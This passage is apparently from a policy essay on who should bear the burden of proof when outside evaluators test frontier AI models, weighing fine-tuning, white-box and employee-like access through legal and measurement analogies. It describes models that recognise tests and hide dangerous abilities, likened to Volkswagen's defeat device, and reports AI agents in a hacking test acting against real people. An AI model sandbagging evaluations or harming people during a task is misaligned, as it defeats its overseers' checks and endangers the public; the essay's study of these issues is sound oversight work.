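AI agents already save evaluators a lot of work. They can write test tasks, run thousands of attempts and read transcripts overnight. Wijk and colleagues relied on them to get through the records of the Hugging Face attack.

But agents replace some of the staff costs with computing costs. Wijk and colleagues' analysis cost roughly $400,000, enough to pay two UK AISI researchers at the top of the ordinary scale for a year. Agents also need supervision, because they often made mistakes in that investigation and misused their tools in AuditBench.

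Confidentiality also limits which AI agents an evaluator can use. An evaluator can't simply send Anthropic's private transcripts to an OpenAI model, or the reverse, so it has to use the developer's own models, which may share the faults it is looking for, or run an open-weight model, which may be less capable.

AI agents therefore reduce the staff needed to run tests and read results more than the staff needed to design tests and judge whether a model that fails one lacks the capability. A team of ten can probably now run tests that once took a much larger team, but it still needs someone who can tell when fine-tuning has gone wrong.

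### Who could use white-box access now?

Among government bodies, UK AISI is the most likely to use white-box access well. Its researchers trained probes and fine-tuned models in the sandbagging game. CAISI might manage a narrow project, but it would struggle to examine several frontier models a year. The EU AI Office could appoint outside experts, as the AI Act allows, instead of building a large team.

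Some private organisations, such as Goodfire and Apollo Research, have more specialised skills. The EU or a national government could hire them, but they also work with the developers they would be assessing.

Any outside evaluator would need help from the developer's engineers to use deep access. A frontier model runs across many chips on private software, so an evaluator's tools for reading activations may not work without changes. The engineers would also have to supply working fine-tuning code, good starting settings and enough computing time. UK AISI says it has "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, but The New York Times reports that its researchers aren't told how the leading models are trained. Without training details, even an experienced team could spend most of a twenty-day test finding settings that the developer already has.

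This dependence lets a developer quietly weaken a test, because slow answers or poor settings can look like honest mistakes. Evaluators can partly guard against this by asking the engineers to run a shared practice test first. If the engineers score much higher than the evaluator, the evaluator knows it should improve its setup before trying the hidden questions.

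## Which premises of the argument survive deeper access?

Suppose an outside evaluator had the skilled staff and computing power to use any access it received. With deeper access, it could fine-tune a frontier model, read the model's activations and run its own tests, so it would no longer have to rely on what the developer chose to report. Would the asymmetry argument still apply?

### The case that access dissolves the argument

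A government that wants to restrict something usually has to show that it is dangerous. The asymmetry argument is that frontier AI should be an exception because the developer holds the evidence. If an evaluator can get that evidence from the model itself, the reason for the exception no longer holds and the usual rule can apply.

Some legal scholarship supports this. *Allocating the Burden of Proof in Sales Litigation* (Stein, 1996) defends James Bradley Thayer's 1890 distinction between the burden of production, which requires a party to produce evidence, and the burden of persuasion, which makes a party lose if the evidence is inconclusive. Better access to evidence is a reason to give a party the burden of production but not the burden of persuasion, because the party has no advantage left once the court has the evidence. On this view, unequal information never justified giving developers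 the burden of persuasion. Deep access would also remove the case for giving them the burden of production, because evaluators could produce the evidence themselves.

Stein also gives two reasons for letting the defendant win when the evidence is evenly balanced. The court saves the cost of enforcing a judgment, and people generally feel that taking something away is worse than not giving it. But Stein was writing about disputes over goods, where a mistake harms either side about equally, and he allows for special cases. AI is probably one, since failing to detect that a model can design a pathogen would do far more harm than delaying a product.

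### What the evaluator would still lack

A developer may stop giving outside evaluators access. Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). Two weeks later, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the institute wouldn't get new models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The companies may have been responding to reported pressure from the American government, so these reports don't show that they had anything to hide. But an evaluator without access depends on the developer's evidence again, however good its own staff are.

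The developer also still decides when evaluators see a model and which version they get.

A government could fix both problems with a law that gives it access at set times, and the EU has partly done this. These problems are therefore good objections to relying on consent, but they don't show that a developer's evidence would still be necessary if the law guaranteed access.

Even then, auditors would lack a record of how the developer trained the model, because the weights don't contain one. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that auditors can't learn a developer's process and reasoning from the trained model alone. Training records could show directly, for example, whether a model does badly on virology because the developer removed the relevant papers from the training data or trained the model to answer wrongly.

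Such records matter more for judging whether a model would deceive its developer than for judging whether it has reached a capability threshold.

### Does the developer still know more?

*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) studies lawsuits over AI and other automated systems. It lists seven things that companies usually have more of than the people challenging them: access to the model, data, documentation, records of how people use the system, expertise, computing power and infrastructure.

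Fine-tuning and white-box access deal mainly with the first of these. Employee-like access can also cover the data, documentation and records, and it may let evaluators use the developer's computers and software. Evaluators still have to bring their own expertise. Buhl and colleagues note that developers' tacit knowledge, such as tricks that engineers have never written down, may be difficult to convey even if the law requires developers to share information.

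Outsiders sometimes know more than the developer. A government tester may have classified information about how foreign hackers work, or employ pathogen specialists whom an AI company couldn't easily hire. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also lists diversity as a strength of outside evaluators. With fine-tuning access, these evaluators could come to understand a particular danger better than the people who built the model.

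But white-box access to a company's public model wouldn't help evaluators examine another model that they don't know exists. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem with models that companies use only internally. A regulator may need to know a system's capabilities and training compute to establish that a law covers it, but may have no power to demand this information until it has established coverage.

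### Does the developer still control the timing and version?

Deeper access barely weakens this premise. Fine-tuning and white-box access determine what evaluators can do with a model, but the developer can still decide whether that access lasts three days or three months.

With employee-like access, however, evaluators are already inside the company and can see new models as they appear. METR's team at Anthropic may be in this position, since *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes its access as covering internal systems. OpenAI keeps more control because its pilots cover selected models for a fixed period. Either developer regains full control if its arrangement ends.

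### Is the developer's evidence still cheaper?

Deeper access can make an evaluator's work cheaper or more expensive, depending mainly on whether the developer also supplies working fine-tuning code and computing power.

Under Hay and Spier's rule, if a model has a 20 percent chance of being above the threshold, the developer should carry the burden of production when the evaluator's costs are more than four times the developer's. Suppose it would cost the developer $1 million to show that its model is safe, and an evaluator working without help $10 million to show that it is dangerous. The developer should then carry the burden. If using the developer's code and computers reduces the evaluator's cost to $2 million, the rule puts the burden on the evaluator.

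However, the $8 million saving is overstated because it leaves out the time the developer's engineers spend helping and the other work its computers could have done.

Outside testing also carries risks, and managing them costs money. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an incident in which AI agents in one of its hacking tests took sustained action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring, then resumed most of its work around the start of October. During a pause like this, an outside tester can't produce the evidence those tests would provide, however much funding it has.

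### Does the developer still gain from not looking?

A developer gains less from not knowing its model's dangers if an outside evaluator is going to test the model anyway. A developer that expects UK AISI to fine-tune its next model on hacking tasks has a good reason to do so first and fix any problem before the institute finds it. This applies only to dangers that the evaluator is likely to test for. A developer might also cut its own testing and rely on the evaluator's, which would be a problem if the evaluator's tests were weaker.

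Access can also reveal evidence that a burden of proof can't. Cen and Alur compare an audit to a statistical test in which the auditor needs strong evidence to reject a starting assumption. A company has no reason to volunteer information if the auditor assumes that its system complies with the rules, but it has to supply enough information to change the auditor's mind if the auditor assumes that the system doesn't comply.

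Stein's article suggests that a party will hide evidence that would ruin its case even if it carries the burden of persuasion, because revealing the evidence would make defeat certain rather than probable. So a burden on developers should bring out favourable results and encourage new tests, but developers may still hide bad results they already have. An evaluator with access to internal records or the model has a better chance of finding those.

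Deep access gives developers an incentive to keep evaluators away from the most worrying projects, or to stop writing things down. Evaluators who can talk to staff are harder to mislead in these ways, provided the staff feel free to talk.

The table summarises how much each kind of access weakens each premise, assuming that the evaluator is competent.

| Premise | Query access | Fine-tuning access | Access to internals | Employee-like access |
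|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer knows more | Slightly weaker | Much weaker for abilities, little change for training history | Weaker for deception and test recognition, little change for training history | Much weaker, except for tacit knowledge and anything outside the agreed scope |
| The developer controls timing and version | No change | No change | No change | Weaker for as long as the arrangement lasts |
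| The developer's evidence is cheaper | Little change | Weaker if the developer supplies code and computing power | Uncertain, because the work needs scarce skills | Weaker, because evaluators can reuse the developer's tools |
| The developer gains from not looking | Weaker for abilities that are easy to find | Weaker for most abilities the evaluator tests | Somewhat weaker for deception | Much weaker, unless the developer limits what evaluators see |

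A legal right of access would do the most to weaken the developer's control over when outsiders examine a model and which version they see. If that right gave outsiders access similar to an employee's, little of the original argument would remain, but no government has that arrangement with a frontier developer.

### How a better test can make the burden irrelevant

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20 percent chance that a new model has a dangerous capability, and that a safe model never fails the test. Of 100 such models, 20 are dangerous and 80 are safe.

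If 20 of 100 models are dangerous, a black-box test that catches half of them misses 10. Ninety models then get a clean result, and each still has an 11 percent chance of being dangerous. A test with fine-tuning access that catches 90 percent of the dangerous models misses two, so the chance falls to 2 in 82, or 2.4 percent, for a model with a clean result.

Whether 11 or 2.4 percent is low enough depends on the cost of mistakes. Suppose that missing a dangerous model costs 20 times as much as needlessly restricting a safe one. The formula from the severity argument, which Stein also sets out for lawsuits, gives the cut-off above which the model should be held back:

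1 / (1 + 20) = 4.8 percent

With the black-box test, the outcome depends on who carries the burden of persuasion. If the government has to show that the model is more likely than not to be dangerous, an 11 percent chance of danger is not enough, and the developer can release the model. If the developer has to show that the chance is below 4.8 percent, it cannot do so and has to hold the model back.

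If the model passes the better test, the developer can release it under either rule, because 2.4 percent is below both limits. If it fails, the government can restrict it under either rule, because we assumed that safe models never fail. With better access, the outcome in this case no longer depends on who bears the burden of persuasion.

The test has to catch 80 percent of dangerous models for this to work. At that rate, four of the 84 models with clean results are dangerous, which is exactly the cut-off.

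### What if nobody knows the catch rate?

Real evaluators don't know what share of dangerous models their tests catch. Suppose an evaluator thinks its test is equally likely to catch 50 percent or 90 percent of them. On average it would catch 70 percent, leaving six dangerous models among 86 clean results. A model with a clean result would then have a 7 percent chance of being dangerous, which is above the cut-off. The evaluator would have to be at least 75 percent sure that its test catches 90 percent before a clean result justified release.

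*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists good elicitation as one of the assumptions that capability tests depend on and that someone has to justify. Barnett and Thiergart think it may be possible to justify this assumption for misuse by people, because evaluators can have fine-tuning access and a model without safety training, while the public has only a monitored interface. If evaluators with these advantages can't get the model to do something dangerous, an ordinary user probably can't either. For models that might cause harm on their own, evaluators would need to know the true limit of the model's abilities, and Barnett and Thiergart couldn't see how anyone would justify a claim to have found it.

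An evaluator could estimate what share of hidden abilities it catches by hiding abilities in test models, as researchers did with password-locked models, and counting how many it finds. If it found nine out of ten, it could be 95 percent confident only that its true catch rate was between about 56 and 99.7 percent. To be 95 percent confident that the rate was above 80 percent, it would have to find 14 out of 14. Even then, the result might not carry over to abilities that models acquire in ordinary training.

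Running more tests helps if they fail for different reasons. Three independent tests that each catch half of the dangerous models would together catch 87.5 percent, which would bring the chance of danger down to 3 percent. But if all three use the same faulty agent software, or the model recognises all three as tests, the second and third may catch almost nothing that the first missed.

The developer may have a much better idea of the catch rate than the evaluator does. Its own team may have spent months testing the model and got far higher scores. It may also know that the evaluator missed an ability in the previous model that the developer's staff found later. So even when an evaluator can run every test it wants, the developer can still know more about how far to trust the results.

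The other assumptions matter too. If fine-tuning taught the dangerous ability to 10 percent of safe models, the better test would flag 18 dangerous models and eight safe ones. A flagged model would then have a 69 percent chance of having been dangerous before the evaluator trained it, so the developer could reasonably dispute the result. A model that wasn't flagged would have a 2.7 percent chance of being dangerous, close to the earlier figure.

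The starting estimate of 20 percent is also hard to justify for a new kind of model. If the estimate were above one in three, the chance that the model is dangerous would stay above the cut-off even after it passed a test that catches 90 percent of dangerous models. The developer probably has the best information here as well, because it knows what data and how much computing power it used to train the model.

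### Does a duty to prove become a duty to give access?

If outsiders run the tests, developers no longer need to produce all the evidence. Much of their burden of production can become a duty to give evaluators the access, time and technical help they need to produce evidence themselves.

Even with deeper access, outsiders would need the developer to reveal which models exist, including those it uses only internally, and to hand over its training records and test results. Barnett and Thiergart would also require developers to publish the assumptions behind their safety claims and justify them to outside experts. Deep access would help those experts check the assumptions, but the developer would still have to state them.

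#### Access

A duty to give access won't achieve much if evaluators first have to prove they need it. Cen and colleagues describe a catch-22 in which people can't justify a request for evidence without seeing some of the evidence first. They looked at 24 cases in which someone asked for the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence, and courts refused to order its release in 21. In one of the 21, the court thought published descriptions of the method were enough.

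They weren't enough for a similar program called FST. A court ordered the release of its code, and an audit found that the program left out some of the DNA data. The documentation hadn't mentioned this choice, which later turned out to exaggerate the likelihood of guilt.

Cen and colleagues propose a three-step test for disputes like these. A regulator could adapt it for an evaluator that wants more access to a frontier model:

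1. The evaluator must be unable to answer its question with its present access, but able to answer it with the developer's.
2. The benefit of the requested access, divided by the risk to the developer, must be at least as high as the same ratio for the minimum access the question requires.
3. The developer can offer a safer alternative if it works equally well.

Suppose the minimum is fine-tuning through an interface. This is worth $50 million to the evaluator, because getting the same ability another way would cost that much, and it exposes the developer to an expected loss of $5 million. The ratio of value to expected loss is therefore 10. A copy of the weights might be worth $200 million but carry a 5 percent risk of a theft that would cost the developer $4 billion. The expected loss is also $200 million, so the ratio is only 1 and the request fails. White-box access on the developer's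 own servers could easily pass.

These figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to agree on. The second step also counts only the risk to the developer, but the theft of a dangerous model could harm everyone, so a regulator would have to add that harm to the calculation.

The third step depends on Cen and colleagues' view that one kind of access can often replace another. Charnock and colleagues are more doubtful, and in the case of FST, documents failed to replace access to the program itself. The requirement that an alternative work equally well is therefore important. Cen and colleagues would also let a company refuse access if it accepts that the court may hold the refusal against it. A developer could then protect a secret it valued highly, but it would have to accept a restriction if the missing evidence might have shown that its model was dangerous.

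Someone also has to settle disputes while there is still time to test. Casper and colleagues suggest a process in which developers can challenge particular requests and get a ruling. For a 20-day test, the ruling would have to come within a day or two.

#### Time and help

Evaluators need enough time with the right version of a model, and they may need to return to it later. Charnock and colleagues recommend stable access to the same model even after a newer one replaces it, so that others can repeat the tests. A duty to give evaluators time should therefore include keeping old versions available.

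The New York Times' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI shows why access without help may not be enough. Cen and colleagues recount that OpenAI gave the newspapers' lawyers two virtual machines on which to search its training data for their articles. The lawyers then lost all their programs and search results on one of the machines. The Times blamed OpenAI's engineers, and OpenAI blamed improper handling of the system. The Times had spent more than 150 hours gathering evidence and argued that OpenAI was better placed to do the search. OpenAI later agreed to do more of the searching in return for narrower requests.

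Help can make a test less independent, so the evaluator would still have to choose the tasks and judge the results itself.

#### Paying for the tests

The case for making developers bear the cost doesn't depend on who has access to the models. If developers should pay because they create the risk, that reason is just as strong when a government runs the tests.

Deeper access makes it easier for evaluators to ask for expensive work that turns out to be useless. In *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a discrimination case that Cen and colleagues discuss, the court first had the company restore a sample of its old emails to see whether they were useful. It then allowed a larger search but made the employee pay part of the cost. A regulator could similarly require a small pilot before an expensive white-box study. Developers could pay for the standard tests while the government shared the cost of more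 speculative ones. This would discourage wasteful requests while ensuring that evaluators could still afford the main tests.

#### Persuasion

Deeper access leaves fewer cases in doubt, but it doesn't determine who should lose when doubt remains. It also changes which arguments a regulator can fairly use. Stein cites a warning from another legal scholar, Vaughn Ball, against counting the same probabilities twice, once in weighing the evidence and again in breaking a tie.

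A regulator could similarly count poor access twice. In the example, poor access has already lowered the catch rate, leaving an 11 percent chance of danger instead of 2.4 percent. The regulator would count it again by also demanding a lower chance of danger because the developer had better information. It might do this deliberately to press the developer for better access, but that reason no longer applies once the developer has given all the access that would help.

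### What severity would justify anyway

According to Buhl and colleagues, two separate conditions favour making developers argue for their models' safety: developers have better information, and the risk is high. In 2024, they thought that developers probably had much better information and that frontier AI might pose a high risk. Deep access could largely remove the first condition without affecting the second.

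In the example, access determines the chance of danger that remains after a clean result, and severity determines the cut-off. The table keeps the starting chance of danger at 20 percent and changes only how bad it is to miss a dangerous model compared with restricting a safe one.

| Relative cost of a missed danger | Highest acceptable chance of danger | Catch rate the test needs |
|---|---|---|
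| 5 times | 16.7% | 20% |
| 20 times | 4.8% | 80% |
| 100 times | 1.0% | 96% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 99.6% |

If a missed danger is only five times as harmful as a false alarm, the black-box test is good enough and there is little reason to require fine-tuning access. At 100 times, even the test with fine-tuning access is too weak. At 1,000 times, a test would have to catch 249 out of every 250 dangerous models, and to show that its test was that good, an evaluator would need to find hundreds of hidden abilities without missing one. For harms that severe, a test that finds no danger probably wouldn't be enough on its own to justify release.

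## If the regulator does the testing, who should bear the remaining doubt?

Engineers who measure machine parts have a standard answer to this question. Suppose a shaft may be at most 20 mm wide, and the gauge has an uncertainty of 0.02 mm. If the reading is 19.99 mm, the shaft could still be too wide. Under the international standard ISO 14253-1, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Geometrical Product Specifications (GPS)* (2023), the uncertainty counts by default against whoever is trying to prove something. A supplier who wants to show that the shaft fits needs a reading of 19.98 mm or less. A customer who wants to show that it is too wide needs at least 20.02 mm, so neither can prove their case with a reading in between.

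*Evaluation of measurement data* (OIML, 2012), a guide also known as JCGM 106, sets out the general theory. It calls the supplier's rule guarded acceptance and the customer's rule guarded rejection. Police use guarded rejection for speeding tickets. If the limit is 100 km/h, they would need a reading of about 107 km/h from a typical radar gun to be 99.9 percent sure that the driver was speeding.

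The guide also describes a third rule, simple acceptance, in which both sides compare the reading directly with the limit and share the risk of a mistake. They usually agree beforehand on how much measurement uncertainty to allow, because a decision based on a reading close to the limit can be wrong half the time.

### Does the doubt move with the test?

When a developer tests its own model to show that it is below a capability threshold, the developer is in the supplier's position, so any remaining doubt counts against the developer. If a regulator takes over the testing and tries to show that the model is above the threshold, the regulator is in the customer's position, so the doubt counts against the regulator. Deeper access could therefore shift the burden of persuasion to the government without anyone deciding that it should.

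A regulator that does the testing doesn't have to bear the remaining doubt, because who bears it depends on which claim the test is meant to prove. Under ISO 14253-1, a supplier who pays an outside laboratory to show that a shaft meets its specification still bears the measurement uncertainty. A government body could likewise run every test used to support the developer's case. If the results were inconclusive, the developer's case would fail, even though the developer had measured nothing itself.

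A law therefore needs to specify the claim that an audit tests. New York City requires yearly bias audits of hiring software, and its rules call for enough data to make the results "statistically significant". Cen and Alur point out that the rules don't name the starting assumption the audit should test. Statistical significance can count against a starting assumption but can't confirm it. If auditors start by assuming the software is fair, an employer with perfectly fair software may never get a significant result, however much data it supplies.

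A regulator could also end up like a reseller, who buys a part and then sells it. ISO 14253-1 warns that a reseller may be unable to prove either to the supplier that a part is bad or to the next buyer that the same part is good. The regulator would have the same problem if it had to prove a model dangerous before restricting it, while the public treated its clean test results as guarantees of safety.

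### A test near the threshold

Take the 100 test computers again, with a threshold of 50 percent, and suppose the regulator's testers get into 44. At the standard's default of 95 percent confidence, the margin is 1.65 times the standard error:

1.65 × √(0.44 × 0.56 / 100) ≈ 0.08

or 8 percentage points. With 400 computers and the same success rate, the margin would be about 4 points. The testers then get permission to fine-tune the model, and the score rises to 55 percent.

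| Score and margin | Range | If the developer must prove safety | If the regulator must prove danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44% ± 8 | 36–52% | Restricted | Released |
| 44% ± 4 | 40–48% | Released | Released |
| 55% ± 4 | 51–59% | Restricted | Restricted |

The burden of persuasion affects the outcome only with the 8-point margin, but all three results come from the same model. Adding 300 computers made the regulator more confident in the wrong answer because it reduced random error without changing how well the testers drew out the model's abilities.

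OIML's guide assumes that measurements have already been corrected for every known significant systematic effect. Under-elicitation is a systematic effect, like the error from a stretched tape measure, but nobody knows how large the correction should be. A regulator that reports "44 percent, plus or minus 4" has left this effect out. If methods it couldn't try might have raised the figure by as much as 12 points, a better range would be 40 to 60 percent, and the outcome would again depend on who bears the burden of proof.

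The simulated audits by Goyal and colleagues showed the same division. Extra queries improved estimates of a rate but didn't help catch a dishonest developer. So a regulator should identify what kind of doubt remains before deciding whether to pay for more test runs or insist on deeper access.

### Do the rule's reasons hold for AI?

The industrial rule gives whoever makes a claim a reason to measure carefully, since they benefit from reducing the uncertainty. This works when they can buy a better gauge. It also works for random error in AI tests, because a regulator with enough money can usually run more tests.

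The case for making the regulator bear the remaining doubt fails when the developer decides whether the regulator may fine-tune the model. If the regulator has to prove danger, a developer can refuse fine-tuning and keep the measured score at 44 percent when the true figure is 55 percent. The rule therefore gives the developer a reason to make the measurement less accurate. This part of the asymmetry argument concerns control over testing, and it applies even when the regulator has better staff and equipment than the developer.

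The standard also assumes that two trading partners can agree on a different rule and that they bear most of the consequences of a mistake. A dangerous model could harm people who had no part in any agreement. The guide treats the choice of acceptance limits as a business or policy decision that depends on the consequences of getting it wrong. A government can therefore use the method of calculation without adopting the default rule.

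*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes an alternative for AI regulation in which a public authority would set the highest acceptable probability of failure, and the developer would use a statistical test to show that its system stays below it. The paper demonstrates the approach on an automatic emergency braking system, where failure is fairly easy to define. It leaves the governance of general-purpose models as an open problem.

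Simple acceptance suggests another option, which is to ignore test results until the test is good enough. A law could require, for instance, 400 tasks, 20 working days and fine-tuning access before anyone relied on the score. Neither side could then benefit from a poor test. But the law would still have to say whether the developer could sell the model in the meantime, which again means deciding who bears the burden of persuasion.

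### Access and burden in other industries

If deep access made a company's burden unnecessary, industries with powerful inspectors should usually leave the government to prove its case.

| Industry | Who tests | What access the state has | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|---|
| US banks | The bank and government examiners | Records, systems and staff; examiners have long worked inside the largest banks | Founders must justify a new bank; regulators must prove their case to impose a contested order |
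| US drugs | The company | Trial data, trial sites and factories | The company must show that the drug is safe and effective |
| US financial audits | An auditor the company pays | The auditor sees the accounts; regulators can demand records | The company must satisfy the auditor; regulators must prove fraud |
| US chemicals, 1976 law | The company, if anyone | Existing studies; new tests only after a finding about risk or exposure | The government had to show an unreasonable risk |
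| US chemicals, since 2016 | The company, sometimes under government order | Broader power to order tests | The government must review new chemicals before sale and show unreasonable risk to restrict old ones |
| EU chemicals (REACH) | The company | Registration data, with power to demand more | The company must supply data before sale; authorities must justify general restrictions |

Bank examination, which Charnock and colleagues cite as a precedent for embedded evaluators, is the best example of access partly replacing a burden of proof. Examiners can read loan files and question staff, so the government can gather the evidence it needs to act against a bank. If the bank contests a formal order to stop an unsafe practice, the regulator generally has to prove its charges at a hearing. But founders still have to persuade the government that a bank is likely to be sound before it can open,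 and once open it has to keep filing reports and holding enough capital.

Nuclear power is a stricter example of combining outside inspection with a burden of proof on the developer. Charnock and colleagues list it among the industries with on-site inspections, yet reactor designers still have to prove that their designs meet the limit on core damage that *Affirmative safety* cites.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees both drugs and dietary supplements and can inspect the factories of both, but the burden of proof differs. A drug company has to prove that its product is safe and effective before selling it. If the FDA later tries to withdraw approval, its hearing rules still put the burden on the company. For supplements, a 1994 law puts the burden on the government when it claims in court that a product is unsafe. Congress chose to treat the two kinds of product differently,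 and inspectors' access to the factories can't explain the difference.

In a financial audit, the company's managers prepare the accounts and the auditor checks them. Auditors can look at bank statements, contracts and inventory, but managers still have to supply enough evidence to support the figures, so the company bears any remaining doubt when it wants a clean audit opinion. If a regulator wants to punish the company for fraud, the regulator has to prove it, and the doubt then falls on the government.

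#### What went wrong with chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 shows what can happen when the government carries the burden of proof without a good way to get evidence. Companies had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before making a new chemical, but they didn't have to run a basic set of safety tests. The EPA could order tests only after finding that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that people were exposed to large amounts of it, so it often needed evidence about a chemical before it could require testing.

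Even with plenty of evidence, a regulator that bears the burden of proof might not be able to meet it. The EPA spent about ten years preparing a ban on most asbestos products, which it issued in 1989. A federal appeals court overturned most of the ban in 1991, partly because the agency hadn't shown that it had chosen the least burdensome way to control the risk. Asbestos was already well known to cause cancer, so the agency's main problem was how much the law required it to prove.

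Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016 and made it easier for the EPA to order tests. The agency now has to decide on each new chemical before it goes on sale. If it has too little information to judge the risk, it has to restrict the chemical until it knows more. Congress therefore strengthened both the agency's access to evidence and the company's burden. The EU's REACH law, adopted in 2006, rests on a similar principle, "no data, no market".

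In these industries, the burden of proof seems to depend more on the type of decision than on how much inspectors can see. Companies usually have to justify putting a product on the market, while governments usually have to justify taking one off. Drugs are an exception, since the company has to prove safety at both stages. Releasing a new frontier model is more like putting a product on the market, though American and British law don't treat it that way.

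This is a small sample of industries, and most of them are dangerous enough to attract both inspectors and strict rules. The burden of proof may also be one reason governments get such good access. Drug companies hand over trial data because they can't sell the drug otherwise. If a government dropped the burden because it had good access, that access might get worse.

#### Where the comparisons fail

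Drug companies know fairly well how to meet their burden of proof, because the FDA can tell them what kind of trial it expects. AI developers have no equivalent way to prove safety, so applying the drug rule to them could amount to a ban, as critics of such a duty fear.

Other differences favour a stricter rule for AI. A regulator can close a bank or recall a drug, but it can't recall model weights that people have downloaded. Developers also replace frontier models within months, so a regulator may not have time to build a case against one.

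The comparisons also depend on a product behaving normally during testing. This is less certain for an AI model than for a chemical, because the model can sometimes detect that it is being tested.

### Passing the test and failing on the road

Volkswagen's diesel cars did something similar. Their software recognised official emissions tests, and in normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The California Air Resources Board's notice *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* put the number of affected cars in the United States at roughly 482,000.

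Volkswagen already carried a burden of proof. American law requires carmakers to certify that their vehicles meet the emission limits and to get a certificate from the EPA before selling them. This encouraged Volkswagen to get good test results, which it found a way to do without making its cars clean.

Outside access exposed the problem with Volkswagen's diesel emissions. Researchers at West Virginia University, working with the nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation, measured emissions on real roads and found figures that didn't match the laboratory results. The EPA and CARB investigated and refused to certify the 2016 diesels without an explanation. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software to cheat the laboratory tests. The matter might have gone unresolved without both the road tests, which gave the agencies a reason to be suspicious, and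 the company's need for a certificate, which gave them the power to insist on an answer.

The agencies also changed how they tested. CARB (2015) told Volkswagen that it was checking cars with a new screening method as well as the standard test cycles. In November 2015, the EPA alleged that some larger diesels had also been rigged and emitted up to nine times the limit (Congressional Research Service, 2016).

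Engineers and regulators call software like Volkswagen's a defeat device. Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, applies the term to AI models that detect a test and secretly change their behaviour, so that they do better by the test's official standard than they would in ordinary use. A model that hides a dangerous ability fits the definition, because a low score on a test for that ability counts as a pass.

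A developer can also create a mismatch by submitting a different model from the one it releases. Ferrara gives the example of Meta, which entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick in a public chatbot ranking in April 2025. That version briefly came second, but Meta had released a different one to the public. The ranking's operators later changed their rules.

The burden of proof is hardest to assign when nobody set out to cheat. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) describes an experiment in which organisms evolved to reproduce quickly except when researchers were testing them. A model could likewise learn during training to behave differently in tests, and the developer could honestly certify it as safe. Penalties for lying wouldn't help, because the developer would be as mistaken as the regulator.

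The AI equivalent of a road test, monitoring a model in real use, is also less satisfactory. Researchers could drive a Volkswagen with measuring equipment in the boot and do little harm. If a frontier model has a hidden ability to design pathogens, the first clear evidence from ordinary use might be an attack. Monitoring can reveal more common problems, such as covert rule-breaking, but to find rare catastrophic abilities, a regulator needs methods that work before release, including fine-tuning and tests of whether the model recognises an evaluation.

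Developers can game the tests in another way even if they have to prove their case. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) proves that a regulator who sees only a system's outputs can keep out every unsafe provider without also driving out safe ones only if every random mixture of failing systems also counts as a failure. Many checklists don't meet that condition. Suppose a model fails if it scores above 50 percent on either hacking or biology. One model scores 60 on hacking and 20 on biology, and another scores 20 and 60, so both fail. But if the developer sends half of all requests to each, the combined service averages 40 on both tests and passes. A regulator who could see which model gave each answer would spot this immediately, so access remains useful when the developer carries the burden.

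### Holding a refusal against the developer

A regulator could carry the burden of persuasion in general but count a developer's refusal to cooperate against the developer. Courts call this an adverse inference. If a party withholds evidence without a good reason, the court may conclude that the evidence would have hurt that party's case. The missing videotape in Hay and Spier's example works this way. When a party has lost electronic records, American federal courts allow the inference only if the party meant to deprive the other side of the evidence.

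Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors of frontier AI draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, with a fair process for settling disputes. They cite two financial auditing standards, ISA 705 and the American AS 3105, but these require something milder than the legal rule. An auditor who can't get enough evidence qualifies the audit opinion or declines to give one, which means the accounts are unverified, not that they are false.

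This milder version has an advantage, because refusals are often poor evidence of danger. Suppose 20 out of 100 models are dangerous, and developers refuse fine-tuning access for 60 percent of the dangerous models and 30 percent of the safe ones. They would refuse access to 12 dangerous models and 24 safe ones, so a refusal raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 20 to 33 percent. If developers refuse equally often for dangerous and safe models, perhaps because they all worry about theft, a refusal is no evidence of danger. A regulator can make refusals more informative by offering a secure option, such as fine-tuning on the developer's own servers, that a developer with nothing to hide would usually accept.

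The size of the penalty could also depend on what the developer withheld. Suppose the regulator has to prove that the earlier model, which scored 44 percent with a margin of 4 points, is dangerous.

The developer allows five working days for testing instead of 20. In tests of its earlier models, the extra days raised scores by at most 5 points. The regulator therefore adds the full 5 points, which gives a score of 49 and a lower limit of 45. The developer can still release the model, because even with this adjustment, the result doesn't show that the model is over the threshold.

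The developer refuses to let the regulator fine-tune the model, and fine-tuning raised scores for comparable models by up to 15 points. The assumed score therefore rises to 59, above the lower limit of 55, so the regulator can restrict the model. The developer can reverse the decision by allowing the fine-tuning and showing that the gain is smaller.

Suppose the developer provides an early checkpoint but withholds the final version. The regulator could refuse to apply the test result to the final version. A developer that claimed the two were equivalent would have to supply evidence, and its approval would be void if it had knowingly submitted an unrepresentative version. Regulators took a similar view of Volkswagen, whose certificates were "illegally obtained", according to CARB's *Air Resources Board rejects VW 2-liter diesel recall plan*.

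These adjustments would be controversial, since 15 points is a guess about a model that nobody has fine-tuned. A regulator should publish its assumptions beforehand so it can't choose a larger number for a company it dislikes. It should also ask only for access it could use. Otherwise, it could demand a copy of the weights and treat the inevitable refusal as proof of danger.

A developer may refuse to share a model for reasons that have nothing to do with the model, such as when the American government asks it not to give the British institute access. The institute still can't vouch for the model. A regulator can decline to clear a model without accusing its developer of anything, provided the law makes release depend on clearance.

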